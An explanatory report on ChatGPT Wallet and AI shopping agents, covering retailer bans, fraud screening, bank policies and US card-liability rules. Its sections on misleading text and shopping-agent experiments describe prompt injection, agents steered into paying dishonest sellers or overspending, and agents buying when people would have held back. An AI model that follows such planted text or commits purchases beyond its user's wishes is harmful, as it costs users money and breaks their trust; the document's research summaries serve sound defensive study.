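Fraud specialists had asked for such data under Instant Checkout. Riskified's *Who owns the risk when AI pays?* argued that OpenAI would have to pass on the user's IP address, device and behavior, or fraud could grow until shopping through agents lost money for everyone. Riskified sells fraud detection, so it benefits when stores worry about fraud, but stores do need some data to judge an order. The `Forwarded` header may meet only part of the request, because an IP address doesn't show how a shopper behaved on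 the site. When a user shops through a dot, the dot does the browsing.

Pogorelec wrote that merchants would have to do most of the adjusting. They may not hurry, since a store that ignores the playbook probably loses few sales while so few people can use the wallet.

### When the risk system says no

Once a dot reaches the checkout, its order can still look suspicious. The order may come from a new customer, with a card number that is new to the store's risk system and a browser on a cloud computer that doesn't move through the page like a person, and an order from a thief's bot would look much the same. The store may decline the order immediately or accept it and cancel it later. Cancelling later is worse for the user, because the dot may already have reported that the shoes are on their way.

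OpenAI is working with seven companies on this problem. Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd help stores identify fraudulent orders. Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe process payments and offer their own fraud checks. If one of them updates its system to recognize wallet purchases, the change could help all the stores that use it, including small ones that haven't read the playbook. Reports of the launch name the seven companies but don't explain what each has changed.

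Some of them had started before the wallet existed. Riskified has partnered with HUMAN and built a tool called AI Agent Approve to help stores accept more legitimate orders from agents. The partnership makes sense because HUMAN can identify the agent and Riskified can judge the order.

A successful order can cause confusion too. In OpenAI's launch video, a dot buys a gift set for $66.30 and then warns that the last four digits on the receipt may differ from those on the user's card. If the user phones the store about a missing parcel and gives the digits on the physical card, staff may not find the order.

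One staged purchase is weak evidence of how often real ones succeed. Reports of the launch give no figures for completed, declined or canceled wallet orders. The share of declined orders would be especially useful because it would show whether the store's defenses or the agent is the bigger obstacle, though it would leave out orders a dot never placed because a firewall stopped it.

### Which companies let agents in

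Companies had announced a range of policies by the time the wallet launched. Most were responses to agents in general or to Meta's Muse, which had launched earlier, not to dots in particular.

| Company | Can an outside agent buy? | Date of report |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No | September to November 2026 |
| United Airlines | No, even if the passenger approves | November 11 |
| Tapestry, the owner of Coach | Not at its own checkout, though it sells through Google's AI tools | October 5 |
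| Home Depot | Yes, if the agent identifies itself and its customer | October 29 |
| Walmart | Yes, within limits set by the customer (planned for November) | October 29 |
| QVC | Yes | October 5 |
| Shopify | Yes, it welcomed Muse | September 22 |

The entries for Tapestry and QVC come from PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Tapestry wants AI tools to bring it customers but wants to keep agents away from its payment page. In this respect, its position resembles the arrangement OpenAI adopted in March 2026.

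### Amazon and its case against Perplexity

PYMNTS reports that Amazon blocks outside agents while it builds its own. In *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, Goswami (2026) described Amazon's ban on Muse as an early sign of the industry dividing into two camps. He thinks retailers like Amazon want to keep control of human attention, which they can sell to advertisers and use to suggest extra purchases.

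Amazon also sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an agent that could shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser and entering accounts without Amazon's permission. Perplexity replied that the agent works for the user and should have the same access.

In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Comet's shopping agent. The judge thought the company was likely to show that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's. An appeals court put the injunction on hold later that month. Both decisions were provisional, so neither settled whether a customer can authorize an agent that a retailer has banned.

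It would be hard to accuse a dot of disguising itself, because OpenAI signs the dot's requests and tells sites how to block them. The argument about permission would still apply. If the courts ultimately accept that argument, a user's Face ID approval would show that the cardholder agreed to the purchase, but it wouldn't give the dot a right to be on Amazon's site.

### United Airlines

United announced its ban on November 11, two days before the wallet launched. It changed its contract of carriage, the terms passengers accept when they buy a ticket. The new terms prohibit using AI agents to "make, modify or service a Ticket" or to buy anything else from the airline (Schlappig, 2026, *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*).

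United defines an agent as software that acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions." Bot Mutiny's *United Airlines Bans Personal AI Agents From Booking Flights* (2026) notes that United hasn't said whether this includes OpenAI's dots. The wording seems broad enough to include them, and the wallet's approval step wouldn't exempt them. The definition also mentions searching for flights, so Schlappig's article warns that it could affect tools that search for seats bookable with miles.

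United cited security and federal rules as reasons for the ban, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, United said that sharing login details with outside assistants can expose sensitive information, and that an agent might make unintended purchases, change an account or spend a customer's miles. United also said that checking in with an agent could break rules that require travelers to confirm in person that their bags contain no banned substances.

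The wallet addresses some of these concerns, since the dot never sees the card number and the user reviews each purchase. But changing a flight may not require a card payment, so the wallet's security check might not apply. The rule about bags is a good reason to stop agents from checking people in, but a much weaker reason to stop them from buying a ticket weeks earlier.

Henry Harteveldt, an analyst at Atmosphere Research Group, told CBS he thinks United is acting to keep another, potentially more powerful company from coming between it and its customers. He also pointed out that flight searches cost airlines money. Travelers can still buy United tickets through sites such as Kayak and Google Flights, he said, so United evidently accepts some intermediaries. Southwest, by contrast, has made its flights viewable to ChatGPT users, though that doesn't necessarily mean an agent can book them.

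### Banks that restrict agents

A bank can let agents pay with its cards but refuse to let them sign in to its customers' accounts. To buy the shoes, a dot needs a token from the card network but doesn't need to open the user's card account, where it could see months of statements.

Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* describes a service in American Express's Agentic Commerce Experiences program, launched in April 2026, that lets cardholders authorize particular agents in the American Express app. Cardholders can also see which agents they have linked and review pending purchases. Both the bank and the customer therefore know about the agent, which isn't necessarily true when an agent signs in with the customer's password.

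JPMorgan seems to treat payments differently from account access. Constantin lists it and the brokerage firm Schwab among companies that block AI agents. But Park says people can add credit cards from Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, to the wallet if they approve the connection in Chase's app.

### The conditions set by Walmart and Home Depot

Walmart decided to let agents buy under its own rules after products sold through Instant Checkout converted poorly. According to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026), Walmart planned to launch Agent Profiles in November, which would let customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, or approve every order. As with ChatGPT Wallet, the agent would never see the customer's card details.

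With a $100 cap, an agent could presumably buy a $93 pair of shoes at Walmart without asking the customer again. That would be a delegated purchase, which OpenAI's wallet doesn't allow yet. The customer would also set limits with Walmart rather than with OpenAI, so someone who shops at five stores with similar systems might have to manage five sets of limits. Walmart benefits by knowing whose agent is shopping and what that customer has allowed.

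Home Depot's chief information officer, Angie Brown, said that the retailer would allow agents that identify both themselves and the customer they act for. Home Depot was discussing with Meta how Muse should do this. An agent could use Web Bot Auth to identify itself, but not the customer. A dot could identify the customer by signing in to the user's Home Depot account, if Home Depot accepts that as identification.

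Both companies' conditions address the security problem without banning agents. This makes a ban harder to justify on security grounds alone, although Amazon and United may face risks that Home Depot doesn't. For example, a stolen airline account might hold thousands of dollars' worth of miles.

### Retailers' motives and the user's choice

Advertising gives Amazon a reason to refuse shopping agents. When a person searches for running shoes, brands pay to appear near the top of the results. An agent told to find shoes under $100 may ignore the ads. PYMNTS's *Amazon Positions Alexa for Shopping to Counter Third-Party Agents* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that shopping agents could threaten Amazon's position as the first place people shop and a place where advertisers reach them.

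An agent can also withhold useful information about shoppers from a store, as Etsy complained that Instant Checkout did. Shopify has less to lose because it mainly earns money when its merchants do and doesn't depend on shoppers browsing its own marketplace.

Amazon may still have good security reasons for blocking other companies' agents, since its accounts hold saved cards and home addresses. But the policy also protects its advertising income, and Amazon's own agents compete with the ones it blocks, so it has a commercial interest in judging them unsafe.

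The argument for letting shoppers use outside agents is that people have always been able to send someone else to the shops. A shopper who is busy, or whose disability makes websites hard to use, could ask a friend to place an order, and the store would rarely object. If retailers can ban outside agents, they can also steer shoppers toward their own, and they have little reason to make those agents mention lower prices at other stores.

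The comparison with a friend is weaker when agents browse at scale, because a friend doesn't check the price of every shoe in the store each minute. Cloudflare argues that agents don't tire, can work in parallel and tolerate delays that would make a person give up. That is a reason to limit how fast agents browse, and perhaps to charge for heavy use, but it doesn't explain why a retailer would refuse an agent that behaves like one ordinary customer.

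Cloudflare takes a middle position, saying that users and sites should keep the same relationship and security responsibilities when an agent comes between them. A store would serve the agent's user like any other customer and could hold that user responsible for abuse. Cloudflare sells the tools that would make this possible, but the principle seems fair. Cloudflare also expects bans to become impractical once most web traffic comes from agents, though Rijo notes that it doesn't give agents' current share or say when they might become the majority.

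For now, large stores can turn away dots more easily than small ones can. PYMNTS reports that about 61 million US consumers start their shopping research with AI, yet 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's own website. If Amazon turns away a dot shopping for shoes, it can reasonably expect the dot's owner to come and buy them directly. A small shoe store that does the same may lose the sale to the next store on the dot's list.

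## When an agent buys the wrong thing or is deceived

A purchase can still go wrong after a store lets a dot in and accepts its order. A thief may be using the card, the shoes may be the wrong size, or the shop may be fake. A web page may have misled the dot into choosing a worse product. ChatGPT Wallet's approval step catches some of these failures. When it doesn't, US law protects cardholders much better against thieves than against their own agents' mistakes.

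### Stolen card details

Both OpenAI features make it harder to steal a card number during a purchase because the store usually receives only a token. The wallet also hides the number from the dot, so a dot that lands on a malicious page has no real card number to give away.

Neither design stops a thief who already has someone's card number. With Instant Checkout, the thief could add the stolen card in ChatGPT, and the store or its payment provider had to spot the fraud. The wallet's security check doesn't help much, because a thief who adds a stolen card to their own wallet can approve purchases with their own face. The main safeguard is the bank's check when someone adds a card.

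The wallet protects the owner better than Instant Checkout if an intruder gets into a ChatGPT account with a saved card, because the intruder would also have to pass the owner's security check.

Delegated purchases would weaken that protection, because an intruder could ask the dot to buy something within limits the owner had already approved. A $60 monthly limit on cat food would cap the loss at $60 a month, but the intruder could have the food sent to another address unless the owner's permission also specified the delivery address.

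### The wrong item or quantity

Instant Checkout left little room for an agent to order the wrong thing, because the user tapped Buy on a particular product. A dot has more chances to make a mistake, because it has to pick a size from a menu, set the quantity and notice if the store has added insurance to the cart. The approval step should catch most errors that change the price. If the dot put two pairs of the $80 shoes in the cart, the total would be $180 instead of $93, assuming shipping stayed at $6 and the tax doubled. But size 8 costs the same as size 10, so the user would have to read the description to notice the wrong size.

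With a delegated purchase, the user might not notice a mistake until the parcel arrives. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) examined when an agent should buy something without asking. It found that even when a product suits the shopper, the agent sometimes shouldn't buy it alone, because the decision also depends on the price, the urgency, whether the purchase is reversible and how much justification the agent has for going ahead. Current models often committed to purchases when people would have held back.

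People drew that line in different places. In the study, having a person label a few decisions helped locate their line more than any prompt or choice of model. This is a problem for OpenAI's plan to limit purchases by amount, category and time period. A $99 pair of running shoes that the store won't take back and a $99 pair with free returns both meet a limit of running shoes under $100, but many people would want to be asked about the first pair.

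### A fraudulent shop

Only merchants that OpenAI had approved, directly or through a platform such as Etsy, could sell through Instant Checkout. A dishonest seller might still have got onto Etsy, but someone who set up a fake online store could not add a Buy button to ChatGPT without approval.

The wallet gives up much of this protection in exchange for working at far more stores. Suppose a fake shop copies a real brand's website, takes $93 for shoes and never sends them. The user approves the correct item and total, and the card network issues a valid token. The token hides the real card number from the shop but doesn't recover the payment.

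People fall for fake shops too, and a dot could be better than a hurried shopper at checking a seller's history. But someone who visits the site may notice a strange return address or badly copied photos, which a short order summary would probably leave out.

When an agent makes delegated purchases, a list of permitted stores would keep it away from a fake shop, while a spending limit would only reduce the loss.

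### Text that misleads the agent

A dot has to read web pages to shop, and sellers or strangers write some of the text on them. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts text in a page to try to make an AI model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The attack is possible because the model receives both the user's request and the page's contents as text, and can fail to distinguish between them.

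Instant Checkout was less exposed to deception at the payment stage because ChatGPT and the store exchanged messages in a fixed format. Misleading text in a product listing might still have affected what ChatGPT recommended.

A dot reads much more, including reviews and pages from stores that have no relationship with OpenAI. The approval step can stop an attack that puts a gift card in the cart instead of shoes, because the user would see it. Approval is less useful when the attack only steers the dot toward one seller's shoes, because the user sees only the pair the dot chose.

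With delegated purchases, an attacker could profit without anyone seeing the order first. The spending limit would cap the loss, but an order below the limit could still go through. Dots have other defenses, including automatic review of risky actions, but a purchase of ordinary shoes may not look risky.

### Experiments on shopping agents

Researchers were testing AI shoppers before the wallet existed. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) had models shop in a mock online store. They randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings and labels to measure how much each feature affected the models' choices.

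All the models favored products in the top row, though they preferred different columns. They tended to avoid products labeled as sponsored and favor those the store endorsed. The researchers also had another AI make small changes to product descriptions to appeal to these shoppers, which could substantially increase a seller's share of sales. A seller may therefore be able to influence an agent with ordinary marketing, without planting any instructions.

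Bansal, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft tested manipulation in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market where 100 AI customers dealt with 300 AI businesses. Some businesses used false credentials or prompt injection. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all the attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-4o sent all its payments to the dishonest businesses when they used prompt injection. The models also tended to accept the first offer, which gave businesses a 10- to 30-fold greater advantage from responding quickly than from offering better quality.

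Dots use GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than any in those two studies, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often it happens with dots.

In a more recent test, planted text led agents to overspend. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents during long tasks, first had agents shop on pages without planted text, where they chose options priced close to the cheapest. When the researchers added persuasive text to search results and product pages, the agents shifted toward options two to three times as expensive, although their instructions had not changed. In one example, the agent saw an item for $13.71 and chose another for $49.99.

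If something similar happened with the running shoes, the user might approve an $80 pair without learning that the dot had passed over a suitable pair for $35. The purchase would be under $100, as requested, so the user would have no obvious reason to complain.

Agents can also spend badly when nobody plants text to mislead them. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which AI agents negotiated with each other in consumer markets. Results varied widely between models, and some agents overspent or made unreasonable deals. The paper also cites evidence that AI assistants run by sellers increase sales and reduce returns, which suggests AI can help people choose products they want to keep.

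None of these experiments tested ChatGPT Wallet. *Preference Is Not Permission* names live storefronts and users' own shopping histories as the next things to test. A good test of the wallet would need both, and real people approving the orders, because the wallet's safety depends partly on whether they notice mistakes.

### What the user's approval proves

The wallet's record is good evidence that someone saw a summary of the order and confirmed it, but it doesn't prove that the summary was accurate or that the user read it carefully.

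The summary's reliability depends on what writes it, which reports of the launch don't explain. If the dot does, one misunderstanding could affect both the order and the summary. For example, a dot that mistakes a European size 42 for a US size 8 might select the wrong shoes and then describe them incorrectly. A separate program that copied the items from the store's checkout page would expose some of these errors, but it would also repeat any false information on the page.

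Even an accurate summary doesn't help a user who doesn't look at it. Before installing an app, Android phones showed a screen listing what the app would be able to access. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) reported that only 17% of participants paid attention to these screens during an installation.

People probably take more care when they are about to spend $93, but a user who has approved 20 grocery orders without a problem may start to treat the Face ID check as a formality. The check confirms who is holding the phone, and that person can pass it with a glance without reading the order.

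This is an argument for delegating some purchases. A user might think carefully about one monthly limit for cat food but barely look at four separate orders. Delegation makes less sense for purchases such as shoes, where the details vary and the user is more likely to catch a mistake.

Steele quotes OpenAI as saying that delegated purchases would come with "clear records of authorization." In a dispute, however, a record of the limits a user set would be weaker evidence than a record of the user approving the order itself.

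### Who bears the loss under US law

Two federal regulations cover most consumer card payments. Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, covers credit cards. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a bank account.

| What happened | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a lost or stolen card | The cardholder owes at most $50 | At most $50 if the cardholder reports the loss within two business days of learning of it, and up to $500 after that |
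| A thief uses only the card number online | The cardholder owes nothing | Nothing if the cardholder reports the charge within 60 days of the bank sending the statement |
| The goods never arrive, or aren't what the store agreed to send | The cardholder can dispute the charge as a billing error | Regulation E gives no equivalent right |
| The cardholder regrets the purchase | No right to a refund | No right to a refund |

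A debit cardholder who misses the 60-day deadline can face unlimited liability for later unauthorized transfers that prompt reporting would have prevented. But Visa and Mastercard have zero-liability policies that protect most consumers from unauthorized charges, so many fraud victims pay nothing. These policies have exceptions and don't cover purchases the cardholder authorized.

To dispute a billing error on a credit card, the cardholder must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. The issuer then has up to two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute. The cardholder doesn't have to pay the disputed amount in the meantime.

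If goods are defective, a separate part of Regulation Z can let cardholders take the complaint to their card issuer. They must first try to settle the problem with the merchant. The purchase must also generally exceed $50 and have taken place in their home state or within 100 miles of their address, though the location requirement is awkward to apply online. Card networks' own dispute rules are often easier to use.

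Protection can also depend on the type of card. American Express small business cards work with the wallet, and the $50 limit on unauthorized charges generally applies to business cards too. But Regulation Z's billing-error rules don't apply to business credit, so a shop owner who uses the wallet to buy supplies may have to rely on the card's own terms.

When an agent makes a purchase, the most important question is often whether the charge was unauthorized. Regulation Z defines unauthorized use as use by a person who is not the cardholder and lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority," and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. If a dot buys the wrong shoes after its owner approved the purchase, the charge doesn't fit that definition well, because the owner gave the dot authority to buy something from that store.

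Under Regulation E, a consumer who gives someone a debit card is generally liable if that person spends more than they were allowed to, until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The rule was written with people such as relatives in mind, and it is unclear how it would apply to an AI agent that uses a token and never receives the card.

JPMorgan blocks agents from shopping with card numbers that customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). The wallet is safer for the bank because the network issues the token and the customer approves each order.

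### The $93 order with two sets of facts

Suppose a thief adds a stolen credit card number to their own ChatGPT Wallet, gets past the bank's check and orders the $93 running shoes. The cardholder has never seen the order and gets no shoes, so the charge is unauthorized. The cardholder reports it and owes nothing.

The store would usually lose the shoes and the $93. Card networks sometimes make the issuing bank bear fraud losses instead, such as when the buyer has passed a 3-D Secure check. It's unclear from reports of the wallet's launch whether its security check has the same effect. The store also couldn't win the dispute just by showing that someone had approved the order with Face ID, because that person was the thief.

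Now suppose the card belongs to the user, who wanted size 10. The dot puts size 8 in the cart, and the user approves the purchase without noticing that the summary says size 8. The store sends what the dot ordered. This is an authorized purchase, so the user has to rely on the store's return policy. If the store refunds everything except the $6 shipping charge, the user loses $6 plus the cost of sending the shoes back. If the shoes were a final sale, the user could lose all $93.

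The answer is less certain if the summary said size 10 but the dot ordered size 8. The user has a much better argument that they never agreed to the purchase, and the approval record would support them. But the store did nothing wrong and had no way to know about the mismatch. Making it pay would be unfair and would give other stores another reason to block agents. It would make more sense for OpenAI to cover the loss, since its software made the mistake, but reports of the launch mention no promise to do so.

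Delegation would make a case like this harder for the user. If the user had told the dot to buy any running shoes under $100, a pair that didn't fit would still be within the limits. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviews it. The user therefore couldn't get out of the purchase just by saying they were asleep when the dot made it.

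### What "eligible disputes" leaves out

OpenAI says the wallet preserves a card's existing "protections for eligible disputes." Newsroom America's summary gives the example of a defective item. It is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether a dispute is also eligible when the item is fine but the dot ordered the wrong one.

The word "existing" suggests that the wallet adds no protection of its own. The bank and the card network decide which disputes qualify, so two people who have the same problem with a dot could get different results with different cards. American Express says its cards' benefits apply to wallet purchases "subject to the applicable terms," Apetrei reports.

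Link, the Stripe service that Instant Checkout users could pay with, goes further with its own wallet for agents by letting users request a refund on an eligible purchase made by an agent they connected to their account. Link may contact the merchant for more information, and it refuses requests that involve fraud or refund abuse. It may not refund every mistake, but users can complain to it as well as to the store and the bank.

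### How the card networks have responded

American Express has made the clearest promise about mistakes by agents. In April 2026, it announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection, a future benefit that would protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an AI agent's error.

The terms in American Express's *The next generation of commerce* cover purchases that differ from what the cardholder authorized. The agent must be registered with American Express and send it a record of the customer's intent. The customer must start a return, where possible, before filing a claim. American Express could then cover the full price and other reasonable costs.

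A claim for the $93 shoes could depend on the customer's exact words. If they asked for black running shoes in size 10 and the dot ordered size 8, American Express could compare the request with the order. If they asked for the "best" running shoes under $100, it might reject a complaint that another pair was better, because under the terms, claims may not be available when the request is subjective.

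The outcome also depends on whether American Express treats the original request or the later approval as the customer's intent. A user who asked for size 10 but approved a summary that said size 8 would have a good claim only if the original request counts. The published terms refer to the intent that the cardholder "authenticated," which seems to favor the approval.

ChatGPT Wallet uses American Express's program for agents, so it may meet some of the conditions for this protection. But reports of the wallet's launch and December expansion don't mention the protection, so users can't assume it covers them.

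Mastercard has stated a principle but has not specifically promised to refund mistakes. Sherri Haymond, a senior Mastercard executive, said in the launch announcement that an agent's purchase "should strengthen, not bypass, the trust built into payments." Visa plans to collect better data about what customers asked for, which would help settle disputes, but someone would still have to pay when the data showed the agent was at fault.

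For now, stores have to answer these disputes under rules written for human shoppers. According to Chargeflow, which sells software for fighting chargebacks, Visa and Mastercard have no separate dispute category for purchases by agents. It advises stores to keep records of what the customer delegated, because setting up an agent doesn't prove that the customer agreed to every order.

That is sensible advice, but a store may not have the records. *Perplexity vs OpenAI ACP*, by Justt, another company that handles chargebacks, says merchants bore full liability under OpenAI's protocol but at least took part in the dispute process and kept control of payment processing. With the wallet, OpenAI creates the record of what the user approved. Unless OpenAI shares it, a store that sent exactly the shoes the dot ordered may struggle to prove that the user agreed to buy them.
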